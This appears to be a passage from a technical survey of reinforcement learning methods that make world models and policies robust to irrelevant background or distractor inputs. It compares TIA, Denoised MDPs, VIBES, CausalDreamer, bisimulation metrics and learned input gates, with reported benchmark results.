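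The agent may not need to experiment to learn this. A shop's orders don't affect demand, so it can gather the same information about demand whatever it orders. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) uses this property to analyse agents that always choose the action that currently looks best.

Developers can also replay recorded demand, which *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) uses to train policies. If two policies face the same recorded demand, neither can benefit from an easier period. In the phone network, replaying the same two hours with and without tuning would show the advantage of 2 in a single comparison. Replay also works when demand interacts with the agent's choices, but it requires a model of how the endogenous state responds to those choices.

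## World models trained on video with distracting backgrounds

CDL and CBM both start from a list of variables, but a robot with only a camera doesn't have one. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and a pixel that shows the cup in one frame may show the counter in the next. Leaving out pixels one at a time, as CBM does with variables, wouldn't reveal which ones matter, because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical and almost any pixel would seem unnecessary given the rest.

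The agent therefore has to learn its own compact description of the scene, called a latent state. A neural network called an encoder computes this state, a short list of numbers, from the images and actions so far. A dynamics model and a reward model both work from the latent state, and together with the encoder they make up a world model. In Dreamer, the family of systems that most of this work builds on, the policy learns from sequences of latent states that the world model generates. Whether the reward model can learn a correlation with the background depends on what information the encoder keeps in the latent state.

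### Why the latent state fills up with background

Dreamer trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the latent state, a reward model to predict the reward, and the latent states to be predictable from one step to the next. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) use a loss that includes half the squared error of the reward, which is a single number, and half the squared error of the image, summed over thousands of numbers.

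Suppose the cup covers 1% of a 64-by-64 image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Leaving a moving background out of the latent state, with a typical error of 0.2 per pixel value, raises the loss by about 243. Leaving out the cup, with an error of 0.5 per pixel value, adds about 15, and a reward prediction that is wrong by 1 adds only 0.5. When the latent state can't hold everything, training therefore favours encoding the background.

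Fu and colleagues trained Dreamer models of three sizes on Cheetah Run, a task in which a simulated figure has to run. With a plain background, even the smallest model did about as well as the largest. With a complex background, all three did much worse, but the larger models did better than the smaller ones. The figure and the task were the same with both backgrounds, so the larger models must have used their extra capacity to model the background.

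*Segment to Focus* (2026) shows reconstructions from a related kind of world model. When the loss covered the whole frame, the model reproduced a distracting video almost pixel for pixel, along with the camera shake and random changes in the agent's colour. When the loss covered only a mask around the agent, the model reproduced the agent sharply and blurred everything else.

Training on rewards alone has the opposite problem. Fu and colleagues point out that a humanoid's centre of mass is enough to predict its reward for moving forward, but choosing its next action may require knowing its whole pose. The pan in the cup kitchen is a similar case.

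### Task Informed Abstractions: an adversarial reward loss

Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), a method by Fu and colleagues, keeps the reconstruction but divides it between a task model and a distractor model. Each model has its own latent state and produces its own image. A learned mask sets how much each image contributes to each pixel of the combined reconstruction. The policy learns only from the task model.

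The reward determines which information goes into each model. The task model has to predict the reward from its latent state. A separate predictor learns to predict the reward from the distractor model's latent state, while the distractor model is trained to make that predictor fail. This is called an adversarial loss, because the two are trained towards opposite goals. The distractor model could make the predictor fail by storing nothing, so it also has to reconstruct the whole image on its own.

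The method assumes that distractors carry no information about the reward and that the two latent states evolve independently, each affected only by its own past and the agent's actions. Leaves flickering beside a road fit the second assumption, but an object that bumps into the cup doesn't. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong. They switched off collisions between objects in one of their test environments, and expect TIA to put strongly interacting objects into the task model.

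They also tested reward prediction directly, which few of these papers do. The task model's error stayed slightly above the lowest possible value during training. A predictor using the distractor model's latent state had about the same error as one that always guesses the average reward, so the information about the reward had gone to the task model. But the test doesn't show whether background information had also gotten into the task model, where a spurious correlation would do harm.

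The adversarial loss could even cause the reward model to learn a spurious correlation. Suppose most successful deliveries happen in the morning, so the light from a window predicts the reward. Encoding the light in the distractor model would increase the adversarial penalty, while encoding it in the task model would improve reward prediction, so training would push information about the light into the reward model's input. TIA can therefore remove only backgrounds that are unrelated to the reward.

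In tests where driving videos played behind simulated figures, TIA outperformed Dreamer over five runs per task. TIA required tuning the weights of the distractor model's two extra loss terms for each of these environments. If the distractor model takes over too much of the reconstruction, the task model loses information the policy needs. If the distractor model stores nothing, TIA is equivalent to Dreamer.

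### Denoised MDPs: control and reward

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. In its example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and affects the amount of light. The bird that flies off when the curtain moves is controllable but irrelevant, the weather is relevant but uncontrollable, and a distant plane is neither. The best action is to open the curtain whatever the bird, the weather and the plane are doing, so the method aims to keep only the curtain.

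As in the work of Dietterich and colleagues, ignoring the weather is safe only if its effect on the reward is additive. Denoised MDPs also require that the uncontrollable variables don't influence the variables the method keeps. The method could therefore ignore demand in the phone network, but not the pan, which can block the arm, or the kitchen lamp, whose effect on the reward depends on where the cup is.

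Many splits satisfy these conditions, including one that puts everything in the retained part. The method therefore penalizes information in the retained part more heavily than information elsewhere. The whole latent state still has to reconstruct the image, so storing the background in the discarded part incurs a smaller penalty. The policy learns only from the retained part and the portion of the reward predicted from it.

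The table shows the average total reward over three control tasks, with standard deviations over five runs, reported by Wang, Du and colleagues. The faulty sensor makes the reward depend on the brightness of a background patch.

| Change to the task | Dreamer | TIA | Denoised MDPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 849 ± 137 | 770 ± 97 | 801 ± 97 |
| Video background | 228 ± 103 | 407 ± 225 | 598 ± 118 |
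| Video and faulty sensor | 212 ± 90 | 261 ± 200 | 563 ± 143 |
| Video and shaking camera | 99 ± 28 | 152 ± 161 | 254 ± 114 |

TIA does much worse with the faulty sensor because its distractor model isn't allowed to contain anything that predicts the reward. Denoised MDPs can assign the faulty sensor's effect on the reward to the uncontrollable variables, and its score hardly changes. A shaking camera moves the figure and the background together, so no mask can separate them.

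These experiments used a simpler version of Denoised MDPs that removes uncontrollable information but keeps everything the agent can control. The version that also removes controllable distractors, such as the bird or the tea towel, took longer to train and sometimes did worse. The results therefore mainly support separating information by whether the agent can control it.

In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (2023), Liu, Huang and colleagues objected that a policy needs every variable that affects the reward, whether or not the agent can control it. A driver can't control other cars or the weather, but has to respond to both. Wang, Du and colleagues had made a similar point about the wind when sailing, so the disagreement is mostly about how often uncontrollable effects are purely additive. When they aren't, a correct split has to retain the uncontrollable variable,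 so the description shrinks less. Liu and colleagues' proposed system allows the groups of variables to influence each other, and gives both the reward model and the policy all the reward-relevant information.

### VIBES: predicting latent states instead of images

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, remove reconstruction altogether. Their method, VIBES, trains the encoder so that the latent state is enough to predict the current reward and the next latent state. These are the two conditions of a bisimulation, which Freed and colleagues apply to whole histories of images and actions because a single image may not show everything.

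If s is the latent state, a the action and r the reward, training maximises the average of

Σₜ { log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) + log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(sₜ | history) }

The first term, reward sufficiency, is highest when the latent state contains everything in the history that helps predict the reward. The other two terms make up dynamics sufficiency. They compare the dynamics model p, which receives only the previous latent state and action, with an adversary q, which also receives all the earlier images and actions.

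Suppose the latent state contains the cup and the lamp but not the pan. The dynamics model will sometimes predict that the cup moves when the pan is blocking it. The adversary receives images that show the pan, so it predicts the cup's next position more accurately. This gap lowers the objective, and the encoder can close it by adding the pan to the latent state. The reward term keeps the lamp in the latent state and the dynamics terms keep the pan, so together they recover the reward's causal ancestors without a list of variables.

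The wall clock helps predict neither the reward nor the rest of the latent state, so the encoder can leave it out at no cost. But including the clock doesn't lower the objective either. Freed and colleagues prove that the objective equals

C − Δ − M

where C is a constant, Δ is the information about the reward and the next latent state that the history contains and the current latent state lacks, and M is the remaining error of the dynamics and reward models. An encoder that preserved the entire history would also make Δ zero. Even unpredictable flicker would cost nothing in principle, because the adversary couldn't predict it any better than the dynamics model could.

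Freed and colleagues therefore state that their theorems don't imply that the model discards distractors. That is the job of a bottleneck in the encoder, which produces 50 numbers whose squares add up to 1 and then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. The standard formula for a noisy channel limits such a latent state to

(50/2) · log₂(1 + 1/(50 × 0.01²)) ≈ 191 bits

An uncompressed image of 84 by 84 pixels, the size they use, is 169,344 bits. The encoder has to discard nearly all of this, and the objective favors keeping information that predicts rewards and future latent states. The policy and the dynamics model also receive a running summary of earlier latent states, which can hold more information, but the reward model receives only the current latent state and the action.

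The noise also prevents the latent state from being exactly sufficient. Any history could have produced any latent value, although most combinations are extremely unlikely, so the latent state can never determine the reward with complete certainty. The theorem that the best encoder forms a bisimulation therefore describes an ideal case. It also assumes that the training data cover all histories and actions. If the light from the window predicts success in the data, the reward term favours keeping information about it in the latent state, and making the latent state small does not prevent this.

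*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* applies the same two conditions to skills lasting many steps and finds that longer skills let the latent state leave out more detail.

### Testing VIBES with videos and room scenes

The Distracting Control Suite adds a video background, changes in the agent's colour and a moving camera to standard control tasks. Freed and colleagues trained with four videos and tested with four others. The table shows average total reward after 500,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs. HRSSM, from *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), hides parts of the image during training and uses a loss based on bisimulation.

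| Method | Average of six tasks | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 | 930 ± 12 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 | 925 ± 21 |
| HRSSM | 599 ± 58 | 598 ± 63 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction | 417 ± 49 | 360 ± 280 |
| DreamerV3-12M | 277 ± 10 | 332 ± 17 |

In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target that appears in a random place. The target determines the reward, but the arm can't move it. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods neglect the target because they focus on what actions can affect. VIBES succeeds with or without the adversary, so the reward term probably keeps the target in the latent state.

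Reacher accounts for more than half of VIBES's lead over HRSSM and is the only one of the six tasks where the difference is statistically significant. Reconstruction wasn't always harmful. On Walker, VIBES averaged 639 with reconstruction and 574 without it, although that difference may be due to chance.

In the second benchmark, Realistic ManiSkill, a robot arm has to lift a cube or turn a tap in front of one of 88 photographed rooms. The background stays the same throughout an episode. The next table gives average total reward with 95% confidence intervals over six runs, or three for TIA and Denoised MDPs.

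| Method | Parameters (millions) | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 3.3 | 562 ± 69 | 757 ± 76 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 1.4 | 509 ± 81 | 365 ± 261 |
| DreamerV3-12M | 10.5 | 607 ± 10 | 851 ± 70 |
| DreamerV3-1M | 0.7 | 435 ± 87 | 105 ± 27 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 | 284 ± 68 | 278 ± 78 |
| TIA | 13.8 | 274 ± 196 | 47 ± 26 |
| Denoised MDPs | 7.5 | 155 ± 80 | 71 ± 31 |

VIBES doesn't differ significantly from DreamerV3-12M on either task (p = 0.25 and p = 0.11), and it has under a third of the parameters. More than half of VIBES's parameters belong to the adversary, which the robot doesn't need after training. But DreamerV3-12M had the higher average on both tasks, and six runs are too few to show that the two are equally good. DreamerV3 also collected about twice as much experience for the same number of training updates.

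The two DreamerV3 models show the same pattern that Fu and colleagues found in 2021. The small one nearly fails at Turn Faucet, while the large one has the best score in the table. There are only 88 still backgrounds, so a large enough model can apparently store and reconstruct them while also learning the task. The 2021 and 2022 methods were originally built on earlier versions of Dreamer, which may partly explain their low scores.

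Freed and colleagues also tested how much background information the latent states retained. For each image, they found the five most similar latent states from other episodes and checked how many came from the same room. For DreamerV3-12M, about 41% did on each task. For VIBES, 8.0% did on Lift Cube and 5.6% on Turn Faucet, whereas an encoder that ignored the background would score about 1.1%. VIBES had therefore removed most of the background information, but not all of it.

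The final test used a simulated snake with 100 links and no camera. Its observation has 401 numbers: 99 joint angles, 300 body velocities and two coordinates for the target's position relative to its nose. Over four runs, VIBES learned faster and reached higher rewards than DreamerV3 or the version with reconstruction. This shows that the method, unlike TIA's mask, isn't limited to images. But none of the 401 numbers is an added distractor. The snake's physical state has 204 dimensions, so the challenge is mostly the observation's size and redundancy rather than irrelevant information.

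VIBES trains its policy on rewards predicted from the reduced latent state, so a better reward model could have contributed to these results. But the dynamics model and the policy use the same latent state, and changing the training objective affects all three. Freed and colleagues don't report reward prediction errors, so the experiments can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward model.

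### CausalDreamer: a reward predictor that receives half the latent state

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas et al., 2026) starts from an existing world model with 350 million parameters, trained on data from 200 tasks. Its encoder, trained only to reconstruct video, turns each frame into a latent state. *CausalDreamer* leaves this encoder unchanged and adds networks that transform its output into four groups of equal size, using the same categories as Denoised MDPs.

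Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and a reward predictor receives only the two reward-relevant groups. The four groups together must reconstruct the original latent state. Jha and colleagues then retrain the dynamics model to predict the four groups. Unlike Denoised MDPs, the system keeps uncontrollable information that affects the reward, so it can represent the lamp.

The agent plans with the cross-entropy method, as CDL does, but it looks 32 steps ahead instead of one. The table shows average scores, scaled so that random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. The altered tasks are the familiar ones with a new background, object or maze layout.

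| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar tasks | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| 6 altered tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

Jha and colleagues checked whether extra training explained the improvement by retraining the original dynamics model for the same number of steps without the four groups. This control scored 0.167 on the familiar tasks, below the original model. They tested it only on those tasks, with 10 starting conditions per task, compared with 20 for the other models.

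The improvement is uneven. One task, in which a simulated finger turns an object, accounts for about 70% of the gain on the familiar tasks. Among the altered tasks, CausalDreamer did better on the three with a new background or object and worse on the three with a new maze. In the new environments, neither model planned meaningfully better than random actions. Jha and colleagues report no significance tests, and the 20 starting conditions don't show how much the scores would vary if they retrained the models.

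To test the separation itself, they also rendered the same sequence of movements with two different backgrounds in each of two tasks, so the true rewards were identical. In CausalDreamer, 21% and 26% of the resulting change in the latent state fell in the reward-relevant groups. When the original latent state was split into parts of the same size, 56% and 54% of the change fell in the corresponding parts. Changing the background therefore affected the reward predictor's input less in CausalDreamer, but still affected it. The training objective encourages the reward-relevant groups to hold information about the reward, but doesn't penalize them for also holding information about the background.

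A change in the input doesn't necessarily change the prediction. Comparing the predicted rewards for the same pairs of videos would test the reward predictor directly. Since the true rewards are equal, any difference would be an error caused by the background. Jha and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The restricted reward predictor helps to form the four groups, but the planner scores candidate sequences with a different reward predictor, which is part of the dynamics model and receives all four groups. The higher planning scores are therefore not evidence that restricting a reward predictor's input helps. Jha and colleagues propose applying the restriction during planning as a next step.

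### The case for keeping reconstruction

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) argues that reward alone is too weak a signal to train an encoder. Each step provides thousands of numbers in the image but only one in the reward, which may stay at 0 until the robot first succeeds. The paper proposes keeping reconstruction, but only for the parts of the image that matter.

TaskSense divides each image into an 8-by-8 grid and uses the previous latent state to predict how much attention each square should get. It darkens the squares with low predicted attention before the image reaches the encoder, and the decoder reconstructs only this filtered image. One loss term favours small areas of attention. Another trains the model to infer the agent's action from the change between two consecutive filtered images. Without this second term, the system could reduce its loss by darkening everything.

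Islam and Huber compared TaskSense with DreamerV3 on six tasks, with five runs each. For the distracting version, they used a random photograph as the background at every step, but kept the camera and the agent's colours fixed. TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 averaged 397. On the original tasks, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. Islam and Huber describe these results as matching, but on Walker Run TaskSense scored 474 and DreamerV3 724. Filtering the image can evidently reduce performance when the background has no distractions.

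The attention depends heavily on which parts of the image reveal the agent's actions. In Cheetah Run, it settled on the figure's legs. A lamp or a target reveals nothing about the action, so TaskSense might darken it even if the reward depends on it, although reward prediction could counteract this somewhat. Islam and Huber acknowledge this limitation, but their experiments don't test it. Their six tasks involve balancing a pole, standing, hopping, walking and running, and none has a separate target like the one in Reacher.

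Islam and Huber also don't test a version of TaskSense without reconstruction. When they made it reconstruct the full image, its performance fell less than when they removed the action-prediction loss or the randomness in the attention. This suggests that filtering the input mattered more than the choice of what to reconstruct. They further argue that a system without a decoder can't learn from imagined sequences, but VIBES does so without one, because its policy needs latent states and rewards rather than images.

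The concern about weak signals has more support. In VIBES, the adversary supplies a training signal in addition to the reward, and two of the six runs on Turn Faucet failed to learn the task without the adversary. Reconstruction is one way to provide such a signal. *StarWM* (2026) also keeps reconstruction and uses attention to select what the latent state should contain. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) instead trains latent states to share as much information as possible with features of future images, without reconstructing pixels.

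Training a world model without reconstruction doesn't by itself stop distractors from affecting it. In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict future latent states in a small grid world, without reconstruction or rewards. They included up to 30 cells that changed regardless of what the agent did. As they added more of these cells, the average distance between predictions for different actions fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, while the prediction loss kept improving. A planner can't use such predictions to choose between actions, because they are almost identical.

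They average the predictions over all actions and subtract that average from each one. Whatever is the same for every action cancels, just as the clock's additive error cancels when a planner compares plans. A distractor that moves with the agent's actions would remain. The lamp would cancel along with the clock, so a reward model would have to get it from the subtracted average. *CF-JEPA* (2026) also learns without rewards and uses only the controllable part of its latent state for control, so it leaves out the lamp too. It also can't handle distractors that block the camera's view of the task.

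## Two re-tests: do simpler methods do as well?

Causal graphs, adversaries and second decoders make an ordinary agent much more complex. If the resulting agent performs better, the improvement may come from the abstraction or from any of the smaller changes that came with it. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, separated the components of five methods that learn distances between states to see which ones mattered. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, tried a simpler method that gives each input variable a single adjustable weight.

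The agents in both studies learn to act without planning. Nearly all of them have an actor, a network that chooses actions, and a critic, a network that predicts the return. They usually build on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which also trained the policies in the experiments on Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM).

### Turning bisimulation into a distance

A bisimulation either groups two states or separates them, however small the difference. A behavioural metric measures how far apart they are. In the standard definition, the distance between states s₁ and s₂ is the largest value, over all actions a, of

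|R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + γ·W(s₁, s₂, a)

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The definition is recursive because W uses the behavioural metric itself to measure this distance. In the cup kitchen, two states that differ only in the time are at distance 0. If the cup is on the tray, a state with the lamp lit and one with it off are at least 1 apart, because their rewards differ by 1.

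Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) applies this idea to camera images. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder so that distances between latent states would match behavioural distances. The method draws two stored steps, i and j, with latent states z and rewards r, and minimises

( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ·W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )²

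Here ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two latent states, and P̂ is a learned dynamics model's prediction of the next latent state. The predictions are normal distributions, so W₂, a version of the Wasserstein distance, has a simple formula. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, the predicted next latent states are 2 apart with equal spread, and γ is 0.99. The target distance is then 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, and training moves the two latent states apart or together until the distance between them matches the target.

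With natural videos playing behind simulated figures, DBC did substantially better than agents that reconstructed the image. In a simulated highway task, its cars drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, a method that predicts rewards and next latent states without learning distances. The driving comparison had only three runs per method.

### Why a learned distance may keep the noise

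Finding the largest value over all actions is impractical when actions are continuous, so DBC compares only what happens under the agent's own policy. Luo and colleagues prove that the full definition assigns distance 0 to any two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise. The policy-dependent version lacks this guarantee, even when the policy is optimal.

Suppose the robot has two equally good plans, one of which earns its reward sooner. An optimal policy may use one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Two states that differ only in the time then have different immediate rewards, so the metric treats them as different and the encoder has to represent the time. The guarantee holds if the policy doesn't depend on the time, but the encoder was meant to help remove that dependence.

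In practice, DBC also takes its rewards from stored steps, many of which come from older policies. The same kitchen state can therefore appear twice with different actions and rewards, and the loss then pushes the representations of the two copies apart.

### Five metrics and two plain agents

Luo and colleagues compared DBC with four later metric methods: DBC-normed, MICo, RAP and SimSR. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) analysed how learned distances can go wrong and introduced DBC-normed. This method limits the size of the latent states, since bounded rewards imply bounded distances. For example, if rewards differ by at most 1 and γ is 0.99, no two states can be more than 100 apart.

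The two agents without a metric were SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP adds two losses to SAC. One trains a reward model on the latent state, and the other, called self-prediction, trains a model to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. These losses correspond to the two conditions of a bisimulation. Four of the five metric methods also use self-prediction, and three of those four predict rewards too, so comparing them only with SAC can't isolate the metric's effect.

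By the study's count, the experiments cover 370 combinations of task and noise. For 20 tasks, the agent receives a list of variables plus 2 to 128 random numbers with standard deviations from 0.2 to 8. A harder version multiplies the whole list by a random matrix, which mixes every relevant variable with the noise. For 14 tasks, the agent receives images in which the background fills 93% to almost 100% of the pixels. The background is plain, made of random pixels, or a photograph or video in greyscale or colour.

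The next table gives the average total reward, out of a possible 1,000, after about 2 million steps. The averages come from the study's results for individual tasks. Each task had 12 runs for variables and five for images. The noise on the variables has 32 dimensions and a standard deviation of 8.

| Method | Variables with strong noise | Images, plain | Images, greyscale video | Images, random pixels |
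|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 502 | 675 | 654 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 506 | 699 | 661 | 529 |
| DBC | 304 | 513 | 288 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | 642 | 692 | 481 | 465 |
| MICo | 552 | 707 | 709 | 526 |
| RAP | 469 | 801 | 726 | 618 |
| SimSR | 843 | 675 | 649 | 564 |

DBC came last in every column. On Finger Spin, a task from the original paper's main experiments, it scored 0 in all five runs with greyscale video. DBC also scored poorly on the Distracting Control Suite, where Freed and colleagues measured an average of 68, about a tenth of VIBES's score.

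Greyscale video is the usual test for metric methods, but it lowered SAC's average score by only 21 points and DeepMDP's by 38. Random pixels were much harder, although they look less like anything a robot would see. A good score with greyscale video is therefore weak evidence that a special loss is needed to remove distractions.

RAP's high averages on images also need careful interpretation. With greyscale video it scored 972 on Reacher, where no other method exceeded 314, and without that task MICo would have had the higher average. Distraction can't be the main reason for the gap on Reacher, because DeepMDP scored only 136 there with a plain background. RAP's published settings also multiply the angle between two latent states by one millionth when calculating their distance, which Luo and colleagues note almost disables metric learning. RAP's different learning rates and larger latent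 states, twice the usual size, may have mattered more.

### Normalisation and self-prediction

SimSR's success with variables may not come from its metric, because SimSR also fixes the length of each latent state at 1. Luo and colleagues therefore gave the other methods a similar advantage by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the encoder's outputs, divides them by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The image encoders already had it. The following averages are for six of the 20 tasks with variables, at the same strong noise level.

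| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

Adding normalisation, a standard component, more than doubled DeepMDP's average score and brought it level with SimSR. But it lowered SAC's score on Walker Run from 635 to 535. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from a basic form of SimSR, and its performance dropped sharply. Normalisation and self-prediction together seem to account for most of SimSR's performance.

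VIBES gave similar results. Without its adversary, VIBES is close to DeepMDP with normalisation. That version still outscored every earlier method in its comparison on the Distracting Control Suite, although the adversary helped. Freed and colleagues suggest that the adversary matters least when the task is deterministic and the images show everything relevant.

### Testing the encoder by itself

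Total reward says little about what an encoder has discarded, so Luo and colleagues also measured a "denoising factor". For each observation, they create others with the same task state but different noise, and calculate the average distance P between their latent states. They also calculate the average distance N between latent states of randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

(N − P) / (N + P)

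An encoder that removes all the noise has P = 0 and scores 1. If P is 1 and N is 3, the score is 0.5. An encoder that recorded the cup and dropped the lamp would also score 1, so the measure detects leftover noise but not missing information.

The score depends on which states the agent visits, and an agent with a better policy visits different states. To compare losses fairly, Luo and colleagues let a SAC agent with its own encoder collect the data. A separate encoder learned from those data using only the loss under test, and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

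Under these conditions, the metric losses removed some noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction helped only slightly, and adding a metric loss generally didn't help. Layer normalisation improved denoising substantially for self-prediction but only modestly for the metrics. The metric also made updates slower. On images, DBC's updates took about twice as long as SAC's, while DeepMDP's took 1.4 times as long.

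Part of self-prediction's advantage may come from the kind of noise tested. The main isolated tests used new random numbers at every step. These numbers are unpredictable, so encoding them in the latent state makes the next latent state harder to predict. A wall clock is perfectly predictable, so self-prediction doesn't train the encoder to discard it in the same way.

### Familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds

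Earlier studies of metric methods mostly trained agents with some background videos and tested them with others. Their results depend both on whether an agent can learn with a distracting background and on whether its policy still works when the background changes. Luo and colleagues tested the two separately. The scores in the tables are in-distribution, meaning that training and testing used the same noise.

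In the out-of-distribution tests with greyscale video, even SAC lost little reward. Colour videos caused a larger drop. All seven methods struggled when the background was a still photograph because each training run used just one photograph, which is another case of the stopped-clock problem.

Luo and colleagues changed some of the published methods to isolate the metric, for example by removing DBC-normed's exploration bonus and SimSR's ensemble of dynamics models. The scores for these methods therefore don't measure the complete original systems. The researchers also measured returns and denoising but not the error of the reward models, which these systems use only to help train the encoder, not to choose actions.

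### One adjustable weight per variable

For a list of variables, Senapati and Hanna propose something much simpler than a distance or a causal graph. They multiply each variable xᵢ by a gate

gᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵢ))

before it enters the actor and the critic. The gate always lies between 0 and 1. Each θᵢ starts at 0, so every gate starts at one half, and ordinary training then adjusts θᵢ along with the rest of the network. The gates don't depend on the observation, so a variable has the same gate at every step.

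Making the next weight ten times larger cancels a gate of 0.1. As long as no gate is exactly 0, the gated network can represent the same functions as the ordinary one, so any benefit must come from how gating changes training.

*TransMASK* (2026) applies a related mask to imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's actions. The mask's total weight is fixed, so giving weight to an irrelevant variable leaves less for the others. Senapati and Hanna's gates have no such limit, so in principle all of them could stay open.

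### Distractors slow learning even with unlimited data

Irrelevant inputs do more than add error when data are limited. Senapati and Hanna show that they can also slow down training when data are unlimited. Suppose the correct prediction is mx + c, where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The model also receives a distractor D, a random number between 0 and 1, and predicts w₀ + w₁x + w₂D. If each gradient step uses the exact average over all possible data, the updates with step size α are

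w₀ ← w₀ − α(w₀ + w₂/2 − c)

w₁ ← w₁ − α(w₁ − m)

w₂ ← w₂ − α(w₀/2 + w₂/3 − c/2)

The distractor makes w₀ and w₂ depend on each other, because D averages one half and can partly replace the constant. Without it, w₀ would move straight towards c. If w₀ is 0.5 too low and w₂ is about 0.93, the two errors nearly cancel on average and the gradient is small. At a step size of 0.01, this combination of errors takes about 1,050 steps to halve, 15 times as long as the roughly 69 steps the model without the distractor takes to halve its error in w₀. The weights eventually reach the correct values.

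The gate on D changes its parameter θ by

−α·w₂·g(1 − g)·(w₀/2 + g·w₂/3 − c/2)

Once w₀ is correct, the terms with w₀ and c cancel. The remainder is negative whenever w₂ isn't 0, so the gate closes. Early in training, the gate can open instead if w₀ is still too low and w₂ is positive, because the distractor is temporarily useful. The pressure to close fades as w₂ shrinks, so a gate may stop well above 0. In simulations with 50 random starts and 5,000 samples per step, the gated model converged faster and more steadily than the ungated one.

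This is ordinary regression, so it also applies to a reward model fitted to observed rewards. But the slowdown comes from D's average and scale. If D had mean 0 and variance 1, all three weights would be learned independently and at the same rate, so standardising the inputs would solve the problem in this example without a gate.

Senapati and Hanna also measured prediction error in a small nonlinear problem with one relevant variable, 20 distractors and two actions. They compared a DQN agent's estimates with the calculated true action values at 20 points, over 20 runs. The gates significantly reduced the error at most of the points. When the gate responded too steeply to θ, training became unstable and gates could close on the wrong variables.

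### Twelve tasks with 40 distractors

The main experiments use 12 simulated control tasks, including walking, hopping, swimming and turning an object with a finger. Each task adds 20 controllable and 20 uncontrollable distractors, following the design of the CBM experiments. Senapati and Hanna trained agents with SAC, TD3 and PPO, using ten random seeds for each algorithm. SAC and TD3 ran for 1 million steps and PPO for 3 million.

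With all three algorithms, an ordinary network given the distractors did consistently worse than an oracle given only the relevant variables. The gates brought average performance close to the oracle's. With TD3, they did about as well as MaDi, a method whose mask changes with each observation, and with SAC they did better.

For SAC and TD3, these scores reflect both slower learning and poor generalisation. Each training run fixes the average of every uncontrollable distractor and the formula that links the controllable ones to the actions, but the test episodes use newly drawn averages and formulas. An ordinary agent may therefore have learned the task but failed the test because the distractors changed. PPO's scores come from the training episodes, so its gap is clearer evidence that distractors slow learning.

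The gates usually ranked the variables correctly. On Reacher Hard with SAC, all but two settled near 0 or 1. On a swimming task where the agent performed less well, the gates stayed at intermediate values, though they were still higher for relevant variables than for distractors. On a hopping task, PPO's gates were also less clearly open or closed than SAC's. A partly open gate lets some of the distractor through, and a distractor that varied ten times as widely would have ten times the effect. CBM avoids this because its mask either keeps a variable or removes it entirely.

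### When the actor and the critic share a mask

The gates worked about equally well whether Senapati and Hanna trained them on the actor's loss or on the critic's. With SAC, separate gates for the two networks also gave similar results. But when both losses trained one shared set of gates, the gates became useless and the agent received almost no reward.

Senapati and Hanna attribute the collapse to conflicting gradients. The actor and critic can need different variables. In the phone network, demand affects the expected return but not the best antenna setting, so the critic needs it and the actor doesn't. But the 12 tasks have few obvious variables like this, so another cause seems likely. The actor's loss falls when the critic predicts a higher return. If that loss can also change the critic's inputs, it may raise the prediction without improving the behaviour, much as a planner can exploit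 an error about the tea towel. The experiments don't test this explanation.

### The comparison with Causal Bisimulation Modeling

Senapati and Hanna also ran CBM, which builds its mask from a causal graph, with SAC. On Cheetah and Walker, the control tasks from CBM's original evaluation, CBM beat the ordinary agent and scored close to the simple gates. Averaged over all 12 tasks, it scored well below the gates.

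One possible reason is CBM's threshold. Some of the added tasks rarely give a reward until the agent has learned to succeed, and CBM may then hide relevant variables from the policy. A gate starts half open and never closes completely, so the agent can use every variable from the beginning. Senapati and Hanna don't investigate the cause.

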